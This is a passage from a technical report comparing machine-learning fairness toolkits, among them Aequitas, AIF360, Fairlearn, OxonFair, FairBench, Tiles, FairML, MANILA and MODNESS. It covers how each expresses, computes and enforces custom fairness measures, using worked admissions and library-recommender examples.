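Another difficulty arose in a case study of a US city that wanted to offer help to the 150 people at greatest risk of reoffending, out of about 400,000. Saleiro and colleagues used the false omission rate because they considered the false negative rate unsuitable for a programme that could reach so few people. The false omission rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6.

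However, the model selected only 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people. Almost everyone was unselected, so each racial group's false omission rate was nearly the same as its base rate. The city would have found almost the same disparity if it had picked the 150 people by lottery. The measure suited the programme's purpose but was of very little use for assessing the model.

*Aequitas Flow* automates the work around the audit. It can use a configuration file to load one of 11 built-in datasets or the user's own, train models with any of 15 methods, search for good settings and plot each model's fairness against its performance. For the audit, the user still picks from measures based on confusion counts.

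### Getting coverage from each library

Most group measures compare one statistic, such as the admission rate, across groups, as *Group Fairness Metrics* explains. Coverage, the share of recommended libraries that are unpopular, is different because it divides a count in one group by a count across all groups. A function that receives only the 800 unpopular libraries can count their 58 recommendations but not the 142 that went to popular ones, so it cannot compute coverage.

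In AIF360, the programmer can divide one count by another:

```
m = ClassificationMetric(truth, recommendations,
        unprivileged_groups=[{"popular": 0}],
        privileged_groups=[{"popular": 1}])
m.num_pred_positives(privileged=False) / m.num_pred_positives()   # 58 / 200 = 0.29
```

The class requires a table of true outcomes, but the recommender example has no record of which libraries were suitable. Coverage does not use true outcomes, so the programmer can pass in the table of recommendations twice.

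In Fairlearn, the programmer writes a function that counts recommendations and then divides the group value by the overall value:

```
def n_recommended(y_true, y_pred):
    return sum(y_pred)

mf = MetricFrame(metrics=n_recommended, y_true=rec, y_pred=rec,
                 sensitive_features=group)
mf.by_group["unpopular"] / mf.overall   # 58 / 200 = 0.29
```

Fairlearn also has a built-in comparison with the overall value, `ratio(method="to_overall")`, but it is unsafe for this purpose. The method calculates a ratio for each group and returns the smallest, so it returns 0.29 here only because unpopular libraries have the smaller share of recommendations. If the system recommended 160 unpopular and 40 popular libraries, the method would return the popular libraries' share, 0.20, instead of the coverage, 0.80.

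Aequitas needs no new code, because it already includes coverage under the name "predicted positive rate". This is a group's share of all positive decisions, which is 0.29 for unpopular libraries. Aequitas has had the formula since 2018, although d'Aloisio and colleagues used coverage for a domain they thought existing tools did not support.

The toolkit's fairness label for this number is less useful. It divides 0.29 by the popular libraries' 0.71 and marks the result, 0.41, as unfair. But it would also mark a coverage of 0.80 as unfair, because 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, even though the system would then select 20% of each group. At τ = 0.8, only coverage values between about 0.44 and 0.56 pass. A system with a coverage of 0.50 would pass while recommending half of the popular libraries and an eighth of the unpopular ones. Changing τ widens or narrows the range, but the ideal is always an equal number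 of recommendations for each group.

### Whether writing code counts as customisation

Fairlearn's user guide has a section on how to write custom metrics as Python functions. If that counts as support for custom metrics, d'Aloisio and colleagues were wrong about Fairlearn when they concluded that no existing tool supported them.

A programmer can add a measure to any open-source library, but these three differ in how much they support it. Fairlearn applies a user's function to each group, compares the results and estimates their uncertainty, as it does for its own functions. For coverage, the programmer has to do the final division by hand. AIF360 provides counts from which a programmer can build a measure, but the programmer must write a new class to add it to the library's list. The Aequitas audit lets users choose from its measures but has no comparable way to pass in a function.

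A head of admissions who cannot program would still struggle to check the factor of 5 in the cost measure. But most assessments involve a data scientist, who can ask the head of admissions for the number. This works as long as the data scientist realises that choosing the number is not a technical decision.

The toolkits offer much less help with the domain bias model. For the recommender, MetricFrame takes a column of group names and a function. It has no field for the domain, the reason for thinking unpopular libraries are at a disadvantage, or the ideal value of 0.80. Fairlearn's developers write that the relevant groups depend on the application and that the data scientist must specify them. *Performing a Fairness Assessment* gives examples, such as speakers of a regional dialect for a speech-to-text system. But this guidance is for people to read, and the code neither requires nor stores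 the reasons for choosing the groups.

A team can write its reasons in a separate document, and a field for the domain would not change the numbers. But if someone later moves the popularity cut-off from 80% to 90%, the document may no longer match the code. The ideal value matters more because the result depends on it, as Aequitas's treatment of coverage shows. It seems fair to credit Fairlearn, and to a lesser extent AIF360, with supporting custom metrics, but neither lets a user state a new domain bias model.

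### Why a new measure is easier to compute than to enforce

Fairlearn accepts almost any function for assessment but a much narrower range for mitigation. Computing a measure requires only a formula and predictions. To enforce the measure, software has to find different predictions that satisfy it without losing too much accuracy, and researchers usually design methods for doing this around particular measures.

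Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders that AIF360 includes, is a simple case. It gives each row of training data a weight:

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

In the admissions data, 40% of women and 60% of men are qualified. Qualified women and unqualified men get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and everyone else gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group is qualified, so a model is less likely to learn an association between gender and the outcome. This weighting promotes statistical parity. The formula has no input for the fairness measure, so a user who cares about predictive parity needs a different method.

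AIF360's other methods include a disparate impact remover and two methods for equalized odds. In *OxonFair*, a paper on a more flexible toolkit, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that most AIF360 methods do not let users choose the fairness measure.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer sets a separate cut-off score for each group. The user can ask for equal selection rates, equalized odds, or equality in any one of the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates. Any other constraint raises an error, according to Fairlearn's documentation. Version 0.13.0, from October 2025, added a tolerance, but not for equalized odds.

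The search is simpler for the constraints on this list because each rate divides by a number that the cut-offs cannot change, such as the number of women or the number of qualified women. Precision, by contrast, divides by the number of people the system admits, which changes with the cut-offs, and coverage likewise divides by the number of libraries the system recommends.

A user who wants a coverage of 0.80 can still get it with the constraint for equal selection rates, which is equivalent for this catalogue. No listed constraint corresponds to d'Aloisio and colleagues' target of 1.

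Fairlearn's "reductions" methods are more open to custom measures. They train an ordinary model repeatedly, changing the weights and labels of the training data to bring the model closer to satisfying a constraint. Each constraint must therefore supply the size of the current violation and signed weights for changing the data, according to Fairlearn's *Mitigation*. A programmer can write a new constraint, but working out how to weight each row is considerably harder than writing a function for MetricFrame.

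Other libraries show that mitigation does not require a fixed menu. Google's *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (2020) describes software that trains models under constraints on arbitrary combinations of rates. A minimum coverage can take a similar form. If the system recommends u unpopular and p popular libraries, the requirement is:

u / (u + p) ≥ 0.80, which is the same as 0.2u − 0.8p ≥ 0

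The second version is a weighted sum of counts, with no division. For the example it gives 0.2 × 58 − 0.8 × 142 = −102, so the system falls well short. The small library fairness_training also accepts users' constraints, according to its *Custom Fairness Metrics*, but only if they are affine, meaning a weighted sum of the predictions plus a constant.

This freedom lets users impose constraints that conflict. In an example from Google, a simple model that has to equalise both true and false positive rates may end up with extremely low accuracy. Together, those two constraints are equalized odds, which is also one of Fairlearn's built-in constraints, so limiting users to a fixed set does not prevent the problem.

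The link between methods and measures explains well both Fairlearn's short list of constraints and AIF360's limited choice within each method. It does not explain the Aequitas audit's fixed set of measures, since the 2018 toolkit did no mitigation. Its first users had complained of too many measures, so the developers had little reason to allow more.

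## How OxonFair, FairBench and Tiles build measures from parts

Some toolkits let users build a measure that is missing from the menu by combining parts the tool supplies, an approach called metric composition. MANILA combines whole measures, while OxonFair, FairBench and Tiles combine smaller parts. OxonFair uses confusion counts, FairBench uses the steps of a comparison between groups, and Tiles uses small functions about people and what they receive. Together, these three toolkits can express far more than a menu can, but all three leave out most of what a domain or legal expert would want written down.

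### OxonFair: one cut-off per group

Fairlearn can compute almost any measure but enforce only a few. Delaney and colleagues built OxonFair to narrow that gap. Its single mitigation method accepts nearly any group measure that a user can write in terms of confusion counts.

The method starts from a trained model that gives each person a score. It sets one cut-off per group, so the university would admit a woman if her score reaches the women's cut-off and a man if his reaches the men's. The user calls `fit(objective, constraint, value)`, for example to maximize accuracy while keeping the difference in admission rates to at most 0.05. OxonFair tries many combinations of cut-offs, first on a coarse grid and then on a finer one, and returns the combination with the best objective among those that satisfy the constraint. If none does, it returns the one that comes closest.

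Each combination requires the confusion counts of every group. Recounting everyone each time would be slow, so OxonFair sorts each group by score once and keeps two running totals. Suppose six women apply and three of them are qualified.

| Score | Qualified? | Qualified so far | Unqualified so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
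| 0.4 | No | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | No | 3 | 3 |

A cut-off of 0.5 admits the first four women. The running totals in the fourth row are the true positives (3) and the false positives (1). Subtracting them from the totals in the last row gives the false negatives (3 − 3 = 0) and the true negatives (3 − 1 = 2). Every other cut-off takes the same two look-ups and two subtractions. (The paper's description of this step swaps false positives and false negatives.)

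With n people, k groups and T candidate cut-offs per group, there are T^k combinations. The cost is at most proportional to

T^k + n log n, instead of n × T^k for a search that recounts everyone.

For 1,000 applicants, two groups and 100 cut-offs per group, that is about 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 steps instead of 10 million. Even with the shortcut, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups, so five groups with 100 cut-offs each would have 10 billion combinations.

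### What users can write in OxonFair

A measure in OxonFair is a function of the four counts. The cost measure from the previous section, with its factor of 5 for rejecting a qualified applicant, takes four weights in the order TP, FP, FN, TN:

```
cost = gm.Utility([0, 1, 5, 0], 'Admission errors')
fpredictor.fit(cost, gm.disparate_impact, 0.8)
```

The second line looks for the lowest-cost cut-offs that keep the lower admission rate at or above 80% of the higher one. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer has no constraint on such a ratio.

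Delaney and colleagues write that OxonFair supports measures that are weighted sums of the counts in each group. Their code also includes predictive parity, which falls outside that description because it compares ratios of counts. They report that OxonFair supports nine of the 19 fairness definitions in a well-known review. Of the other ten, four, such as calibration, depend on scores instead of decisions, and the paper classes six as individual fairness. By their count, Fairlearn can enforce four of the nine.

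After defining a measure, the user can ask for its average, minimum or maximum over the groups, or for a difference or ratio between them. OxonFair's `.ratio` is an average over all pairs of groups, so it matches the four-fifths rule only when there are two groups. If three groups have admission rates of 50%, 50% and 38%, the pairs have ratios of 1, 0.76 and 0.76, which average 0.84. These rates would satisfy a constraint that the average be at least 0.8, even though the third group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest.

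A minimum across groups can express a kind of fairness that a difference between groups cannot. The difference can shrink because the better-off group does worse, which researchers call levelling down. With `fit(gm.accuracy, gm.recall.min, 0.7)`, the user asks for the most accurate cut-offs at which every group has a true positive rate of at least 70%. Delaney and colleagues suggest this for cancer detection, where missing more cases in one group would not help anyone in another.

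OxonFair can also pass a measure the counts for the whole population along with those for one group, which coverage requires. The target of 0.80 cannot be enforced directly, because the minimum and maximum do not refer to a particular group. The programmer can instead divide each group's share of the recommendations by its share of the catalogue, which gives 0.29 / 0.80 = 0.36 for unpopular libraries and 0.71 / 0.20 = 3.55 for popular ones. Requiring both ratios to be at least 0.95 would then keep coverage between 0.76 and 0.81. But the search also needs an objective, and using accuracy would require the missing record of which libraries suited which projects.

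Conditional measures, such as the comparison within programmes in the Berkeley case, use the same counts with weights. Each applicant's weight is the total number of applicants to the programme divided by the number from that applicant's group. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply to a programme that admits 60% of each, and 80 women and 20 men apply to one that admits 20% of each. The overall admission rates are 28% for women and 52% for men. In each programme, the weights are 5 for the smaller group and 1.25 for the larger, which makes both overall rates 40%. OxonFair can equalise weighted rates in the same way as ordinary ones.

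### How OxonFair compares with Fairlearn

Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairlearn's reductions method, using models with default settings. They measured fairness by equal opportunity, calculated as the difference in true positive rates between groups on test data.

| Model and data | Fairlearn: accuracy | Fairlearn: gap | OxonFair: accuracy | OxonFair: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 81% | 8.8% | 81% | 1.1% |
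| Random forest, Adult | 86% | 7.5% | 86% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, heart attack complications | 89% | 11.8% | 87% | 2.9% |

Fairlearn's models had memorised the training data, so their true positive rate on that data was 100% in every group, and Fairlearn had no gap to correct. OxonFair chose its cut-offs on validation data held out from training.

These results bear more on where to enforce fairness than on which toolkit is better. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning can prevent this kind of memorising on tabular data, and that OxonFair and Fairlearn are then largely comparable on standard measures. They also altered the heart attack data to make it less fair. The university would do well to set some applications aside, whichever toolkit it uses.

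Validation data does not guarantee a small gap either, and sometimes there is too little of it. In a test on COMPAS with three racial groups, Delaney and colleagues used a second model to estimate group membership and enforced each measure on the training data. They required a statistical parity difference below 2.5%, but on test data it fell only from 14.9% to 9.7%, while accuracy dropped from 66% to 62%. They write that all the measures improved, but the difference in rejection rates rose slightly, from 5.009% to 5.022%. One group had only 350 people in the test set, so some of these changes may be noise.

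The running times for enforcing statistical parity on the Adult dataset show the effect of the exponent. OxonFair's times include 0.6 seconds for training the model.

| Racial groups | Fairlearn | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 25.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 28.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 47.0 s | 43.5 s |

A version of OxonFair without the running totals took 411 seconds for four groups. With them, the search took 54 times as long for five groups as for four, and it would take almost 40 minutes for six if the time grew by the same factor again. The search would therefore quickly become too slow for comparing combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group.

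OxonFair is also limited to yes-or-no decisions, so a system that sets salaries or ranks candidates does not fit unless the user turns its output into such decisions. With one cut-off per group, its solutions for equalized odds are worse than necessary. Splitting each group further and giving the parts different cut-offs fixes this. However, Delaney and colleagues strongly advise against enforcing equalized odds at all, because it can make both kinds of error more common in the better-off groups.

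The legal expert would probably object first to using separate cut-offs for women and men. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. If the university may not use separate cut-offs, it can still measure fairness with OxonFair.

### FairBench: four choices that make a measure

FairBench assesses systems and leaves mitigation to other tools. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, argue that researchers define each fairness measure as a single block, which makes it hard to carry an idea from one measure to another. They split measures into four choices:

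bias = ⊙ over pairs (Sᵢ, Sⱼ) in C of [ F(Sᵢ) ⊘ F(Sⱼ) ]

F is the base measure, which gives each group a value, such as its admission rate. C is the set of pairs of groups to compare. The symbol ⊘ stands for the comparison, such as subtraction, and ⊙ for the reduction, which turns the results for all pairs into one number, such as their maximum.

Two known measures show how this works. The p-rule is the smaller of two groups' positive rates divided by the larger, so 1 minus the p-rule measures bias. This bias measure uses the positive rate as its base measure, compares the groups in both orders with 1 − F(Sᵢ)/F(Sⱼ), and keeps the maximum. The difference in false positive rates uses the false positive rate as its base measure and replaces the division with subtraction. The table shows both measures for the university, with women as the first group, and the p-rule for the software libraries,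 with unpopular libraries as the first group.

| Measure | First group against second | Second against first | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p-rule, university | 1 − 0.35/0.50 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.50/0.35 = −0.43 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate difference, university | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 − p-rule, libraries | 1 − 0.0725/0.71 = 0.898 | 1 − 0.71/0.0725 = −8.79 | 0.898 |

The recommender selects unpopular libraries at 0.102 times the rate of popular ones, which gives a bias of 0.898, where 0 means equal treatment.

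Changing one choice can change both the result and what it refers to. If C pairs each group with the whole catalogue, whose selection rate is 20%, the maximum becomes 1 − 0.20/0.71 = 0.72. That maximum comes from the popular libraries, whose rate is further above the overall rate, in relative terms, than the unpopular libraries' rate is below it. A reader who saw only 0.72 might mistake it for the unpopular libraries' shortfall, which is 1 − 0.0725/0.20 = 0.64. FairBench keeps the intermediate values so users can trace where a number came from.

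Some combinations are useless. With signed differences and the mean as the reduction, the university's two results are −0.15 and 0.15, which average 0 and would do so however unfair the system was. With absolute relative differences and the maximum, the libraries get a bias of 8.79 on what looks like a scale from 0 to 1. The formula permits both combinations, but by default FairBench applies only reductions that suit the type of report, according to its *Reports*.

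Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also fit individual fairness into the scheme by treating each person as a group of one. The bias is then the largest ratio, over all pairs of people, of the distance between their outcomes to the distance between their records. This goes beyond the formula, because the comparison now uses people's records as well as their values of F. Someone still has to supply the distance between two applicants.

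### What later versions of FairBench added

The 2024 paper already covered several sensitive attributes at once, including combinations such as race and gender. The current documentation adds partial membership of a group and measures for ranking and regression, which predicts a number. According to its README, FairBench has more than 300 measures that users can call by name. The names show which choices each measure combines. For example, `pairwise_maxrel_pr` compares pairs of groups by the maximum relative difference in positive rates, and would return 0.898 for the libraries. FairBench's *Benchmarks* covers ready-made tests for image, graph and language models.

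Another addition is a report for prEN 18283, a draft European standard on bias. It keeps every comparison between subgroups instead of reducing them to one value. This avoids the problem with the 0.72 but, according to the documentation, makes the report hard to read.

A user who starts with FairBench's *Full reports* works in a different order from the four steps at the start of this report, first computing everything and then asking stakeholders which of the apparent problems matter. The example report has 12 base measures and 11 reductions, so it can contain up to 132 values. Such a table may reveal a disparity that nobody thought to look for, but it is weaker as evidence of fairness, because an organisation can choose its measures after seeing which ones it passes. The university, for example, could report its equal true positive rates and omit the 0.15 gap in admission rates.

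Many small subgroups make the problem worse. In the tutorial, the subgroup of Native American women has only one member, and a maximum or minimum over all groups can depend entirely on her. The tutorial recommends leaving out groups with fewer than ten people, but its example includes them.

FairBench also has "stamps", which are popular fairness definitions with caveats and recommendations attached. According to FairBench's *Filters*, these come from a database on social and technical concerns compiled by MAMMOth, a European Union research project. One recommendation is to ask affected groups about the impact of errors. This is more guidance than AIF360 or Fairlearn prints with a result.

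But a stamp's description can be wrong about what its number measures. In the example in FairBench's *Report exploration*, the stamp for "differential fairness" compares the groups' accuracy, but according to its description, the value indicates disparate impact, which concerns positive rates. The university's system is right about 89% of the women and 86% of the men, so the stamp would show a bias of 0.03. The admissions office might then conclude that disparate impact was negligible, although the value calculated from positive rates is 0.30.

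FairBench, unlike Fairlearn, lets a programmer attach a description and an ideal value, such as 0.80 for coverage, to a custom result. In this way, it arguably stores a small part of the reasoning behind a measure, although the programmer doesn't have to provide either one.

### Tiles and the AR metamodel: fairness by need

OxonFair and most of FairBench's measures start from predictions. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, start from a distribution of goods. Their AR metamodel is a template for describing fairness problems, and has four elements:

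- agents, the people who may receive something
- resources, the things they may receive
- attributes, which are functions that give a fact about one agent or one resource, such as how much a person needs or how much a grant is worth
- an outcome, which is a set of pairs that state who receives what

A fairness measure takes an outcome and returns a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). Write r(a) for the total value of what agent a receives and q(a) for what a needs. Two of the paper's definitions are then:

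equality = 1 if r(a) = r(b) for all agents a and b, otherwise 0

equity = 1 if r(a) ≥ q(a) for every agent a, otherwise 0

In the paper's example, six people apply for a subsidy, and the available grants are worth 10, 20 or 30. The last column below shows one of the paper's outcomes. The other two columns show the same total of 120 distributed differently.

| | Need | Equal split | Split by need | Reverse of need |
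|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Bob | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Carol | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| David | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Eve | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Frank | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| **Equality** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Equity** | | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People's needs differ and add up to exactly 120, so no allocation of 120 satisfies both definitions. With 180, everyone could receive 30, which would satisfy both. Equality alone is also satisfied if nobody receives anything.

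The confusion counts are the same for all three allocations. Everyone needs a grant and gets one, so each column has six true positives and no errors. An analyst could instead count a grant as positive only if it covers the person's need, but would then have to compare the amounts, which is the whole definition of fairness here, before passing the data to the toolkit.

Other numerical measures can also fail to account for need. Jain's index, which Mendez and Kampik borrow from computer networking, measures how evenly people share a resource. It is the square of the total amount, divided by the number of people times the sum of the squared amounts. Both the split by need and its reverse score 120² / (6 × 2,800) = 0.86, because the index depends only on the amounts, not on who gets them.

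The metamodel can also express preferences. In another example, five people each receive a large or a small jacket. Bob has a large one but would prefer a small one, and Carol has a small one but would prefer a large one. A measure that only checks whether everyone has a jacket returns 1. A measure of envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer what someone else received, returns 0 until Bob and Carol swap.

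Mendez and Kampik also prove that equality is a special case of strict equity, in which everyone gets exactly what they need. The proof picks one person and defines everybody's need as whatever that person received. This is correct, but it sets the needs after the allocation, so it doesn't show that an equal split would meet Carol's actual needs.

### How Tiles turns a definition into a program

Tiles is the software for the metamodel. Each tile is a small function with a declared type of input and output, and the user joins tiles into a pipeline. The two definitions become:

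equality = all-equal(accumulates(all-agent))

equity = all-at-least(accumulates(all-agent), needs(all-agent))

In the second pipeline, `all-agent` lists the applicants, `accumulates` and `needs` look up what each one received and needed, and `all-at-least` compares the two lists. The paper proves that both pipelines match the formulas. The types let the software reject a badly joined pipeline before it runs, such as one that sends a list of people to a tile that takes numbers.

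Tiles began as a visual language. In *A Clearer View on Fairness*, Mendez, Kampik and colleagues draw pipelines for different definitions of a fair childcare subsidy. One requires the same amount per family and another the same amount per child. The per-child pipeline adds a branch that looks up the number of children and a tile that divides by it. If families with one, two and three children receive 100, 200 and 300, the per-child pipeline returns "fair" and the per-family one "unfair". Two officials who disagree about the subsidy could point to where their definitions differ in the diagram.

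Type checks do not catch errors of meaning. One of Mendez and Kampik's examples, based on COMPAS, uses the absolute correlation between false positives and a protected attribute as its fairness measure. A system with no correlation would score 0, which the paper defines as unfair. The measure should be 1 minus the absolute correlation. Both versions are numbers from 0 to 1, so the type check would accept either. The paper also labels the example "equalized odds", although the measure leaves out false negatives.

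Most of the evidence for Tiles comes from small worked examples. Mendez and Kampik say that they use toy examples and have not studied whether people find the pipelines readable. The earlier paper included a plan to show the framework to domain experts and decision-makers. Work on the metamodel has continued with *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), but it is too early to assume that an official would find a pipeline easier to check than the sentence "everyone gets at least what they need".

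### What each tool can express, and who could use it

Sorting measures by the information they need gives a clearer comparison than counting them.

| What the measure depends on | Example | OxonFair | FairBench's formula | AR metamodel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion counts per group | Equal opportunity | Yes, and can enforce it | Yes | Yes |
| Scores per group | Difference between score curves | No | Yes | Not shown |
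| An amount and a need per person | Equity | No | Yes, with a new base measure | Yes |
| One person's view of another's share | Envy-freeness | No | Only if the comparison can use the people themselves | Yes |

The third row shows that fairness by need does not strictly require a new metamodel. FairBench's formula can express it if each applicant is a group of one, the base measure is the amount received divided by the amount needed, there is no comparison, and the reduction is the minimum. The result is 1 for the split by need and 20/30 = 0.67 for the equal split, and equity holds whenever the result is at least 1. A Fairlearn user could get a similar result by passing in needs as the true labels and grants as the predictions. The AR metamodel's advantage is that its definition names "need" explicitly, so a domain expert might question the figures.

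Envy-freeness is harder because the value of Bob's jacket depends on who judges it. A base measure gives each group one value, so it cannot represent Carol's opinion of what Bob received.

OxonFair's developers hope that policymakers and domain experts will specify measures directly. This requires writing Python, although a head of admissions could probably choose the four weights in the cost measure with an explanation. FairBench has a browser interface that guides users through most of the steps and exports the code, but Krasanakis and Papadopoulos write that reading its reports requires familiarity with both the library and the mathematics. Mendez and Kampik list better modelling tools as future work.

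People can build fairness measures from parts without writing code. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a tool for people who may be affected by an AI system's decisions. Participants in the study could pick one of eight common measures, combine several, or construct their own formula. They could also write rules about the decision process, such as a rule that a given feature must not contribute to the outcome. OxonFair's confusion-count measures cannot express such a rule, because two systems can make the same decisions for different reasons.

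The choice of parts also affects who can discuss fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) breaks group fairness into four questions: what benefits or harms the people concerned, which groups to compare, what gives some people within a group a stronger claim than others, and what pattern of distribution is just. For the university, if claims depend on qualification and the just pattern is equality, the measure is equal opportunity. If every applicant has the same claim, the same pattern leads to statistical parity. An admissions officer can argue about who has a claim to a place without knowing what a false negative is. FairBench's four choices lead to the same measures, but choosing a "comparison" and a "reduction" requires a data scientist's knowledge.

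*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) derives eight measures from three dimensions, including whether to compare individuals or groups, and weights them according to stakeholders' preferences. However, the paper approximated those preferences from the literature in its experiments and left studies with actual users for future work.

None of the three tools produces a domain bias model that a domain or legal expert could sign. OxonFair stores a column of groups and a function. FairBench can add a target, a description and some general caveats, but not a particular university's reasons for suspecting a bias against women. The AR metamodel comes closest in vocabulary, since it names the people, the goods and the relevant facts about them. But its scenario lists the actual agents and their needs, so it describes one dataset, whereas a domain bias model should also hold for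 next year's applicants. The version in *A Clearer View on Fairness* had an identifier for the context, such as the country that pays the subsidy. The 2025 version has no separate element for it, so the country and its subsidy rules would have to go in another document.

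## How FairML, MANILA and MODNESS generate assessments from a specification

In model-driven engineering, the user writes a structured specification and a generator turns it into code. Engineers call the specification a model, which is different from a machine-learning model. A metamodel lists the elements that a specification may contain and how they fit together. The generator fills in templates, which are pieces of code with gaps. If a specification sets a tolerance of 0.2, the generator writes 0.2 into the gap for the tolerance.

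Generating assessments from a specification could supply a domain bias model that experts can read and a program can use, which OxonFair, FairBench and Tiles lack. But a mistake in a template ends up in every assessment that uses it, and people who chose the tool to avoid programming are unlikely to look for mistakes in the code. FairML and MANILA generate complete experiments but use only existing measures. MODNESS also lets users define new biases and measures, but the script its developers published for one new measure would classify every system as biased.

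### FairML: a wizard and a list of measures

*Towards Model-based Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning* (Yohannis and Kolovos, 2022) introduced FairML for people with little experience of programming or fairness. (An unrelated, older library for auditing predictive models has the same name.) A FairML specification is a text file in YAML, a plain format of names and values. It lists the dataset, the classifiers to train, the measures to compute and any mitigation methods to try. The generator turns this file into a Python script and a notebook, which users can run and edit.

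Users who don't know which measures to list can start with a wizard, a series of questions in a command window. A decision tree maps their answers to suitable measures and mitigation methods. In the tutorial in York and Maastricht Data Science Group's *FairML*, one question is whether to "measure equal fairness", and the default answer is false. A user who doesn't understand the question can keep the default and unknowingly choose between definitions of fairness.

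Users can add a measure later by typing one line at the end of the specification and running the generator again. The tutorial does this with `theil_index`, the Theil index, which measures how unevenly a benefit is spread among individuals. AIF360, which FairML uses for its measures, already has a function for the Theil index but not for coverage, so coverage can't be added this way.

The user could still add coverage to the generated script, since FairML's developers invite people to edit the generated files. But the specification would then no longer describe the whole assessment, and running the generator again would presumably overwrite the change.

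Yohannis and Kolovos found that FairML needed fewer lines than handwritten code to produce comparable values. "Comparable" is fairly loose here, because the project's tests compare the generated scripts with AIF360's own examples and accept differences of up to 0.1. A script that gave the university a statistical parity difference of −0.06 instead of −0.15 would pass. The number of lines is also little evidence of whether a beginner can choose the right measure.

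### MANILA: only experiments that run

A user of FairML can write a specification whose parts do not work together. *Democratizing Quality-Based Machine Learning Development through Extended Feature Models* (d'Aloisio, Di Marco and Stilo, 2023) presents MANILA, which is designed to prevent this by using a feature model. A feature model describes a family of similar products by listing their possible parts and the rules for combining them. For example, a car maker's feature model might require exactly one engine and allow an optional tow bar, except on cars with the smallest engine. In MANILA, the products are experiments that compare machine-learning models and mitigation methods.

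Users of the first version of MANILA had to install a plug-in for Eclipse, a programming environment, and edit the configuration there (Ecosyste.ms, *MANILA Framework*, 2022). *MANILA* (d'Aloisio, 2025) describes a later version with a web form, which disables options that conflict with earlier choices and shows the reason. For example, a user who has picked a mitigation method cannot choose regression, because the available methods do not support it. Picking a multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network, disables Reweighing, presumably because the network's software could not use row weights.

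These rules guarantee that an experiment runs, which d'Aloisio points out FairML does not, but users can still specify the wrong experiment. The university could enter men as the unprivileged group, or choose a measure that ignores qualifications when the experts wanted to take them into account. The web form includes questions adapted from FairML to help users choose measures.

MANILA then trains every permitted combination of the selected models and mitigation methods, computes the measures and picks the best combination. It can combine several measures into one score using their mean, weighted sum or minimum. It can also produce a Pareto front, which leaves out a combination only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose two admissions systems have the following scores, where a fairness of 1 means equal admission rates.

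| | Accuracy | Fairness | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.70 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

System A ranks first by the mean and system B by the minimum. The Pareto front includes both, because A is more accurate and B is fairer. With the mean, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy makes up for a loss of 0.01 in fairness. Whether that exchange is acceptable is a value judgement that the admissions office should make, although the form presents it as a technical setting called the trade-off strategy.

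Metric composition in MANILA is therefore mainly a way to choose between systems, not to build new measures.

d'Aloisio evaluated the web version by repeating three published experiments on a mitigation method that he had helped to develop. The original experiments took almost 200 lines of code, while MANILA required none. He found no statistically significant difference between the original results and MANILA's on any measure. The lowest p-value was 0.08, just above the usual limit of 0.05. This is only weak evidence that the results agree, because a test on a small number of results can miss a real difference. The average results were also close, however, and fell within the standard deviation of the original ones.

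### MODNESS: a bias definition without a dataset

FairML and MANILA both start from a dataset and a list of measures. In MODNESS, the user first defines the bias and then connects it to data. d'Aloisio and colleagues provide a domain-specific language for this, a small formal language made for one kind of task. The definition for the recommender of software libraries contains the following information, in simplified notation:

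```
domain:              recommender systems
source of the bias:  wrong algorithm behaviour
sensitive variable:  popularity (popular or unpopular)
positive outcome:    recommendation
unprivileged group:  unpopular libraries
privileged group:    popular libraries
```

This is a domain bias model that a program can process, with no file names, columns or cut-offs. The same fields work for the university.

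The "source" field is of limited use. The user picks from a fixed list of causes, such as human discrimination or wrong sampling of the data. The university's definition gives wrong sampling as the source, although at this stage nobody has looked at the data or established that there is a bias. No field records the evidence for the suspicion, and the printed scripts do not use the source.

### From the definition to a script

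The user specifies an analysis by adding a scope and mapping each part of the bias definition to a table. The data for the library example cover 5,200 Java projects and 31,817 libraries, according to the first version of d'Aloisio and colleagues' paper.

| Bias definition | Table of libraries |
|---|---|
| Popularity | `frequency`, the number of projects that use a library |
| Popular library | Frequency above that of 80% of the libraries |
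| Unpopular library | Any other library |
| Recommendation | A value in the top fifth of the `ranking` column |

Because the bias definition is separate, several analyses can share it. d'Aloisio and colleagues show this with a recommender for Arduino projects, which are do-it-yourself electronics built around small circuit boards. One analysis divides the projects by how many people viewed them, and another by how many "respects", or signs of appreciation, they received.

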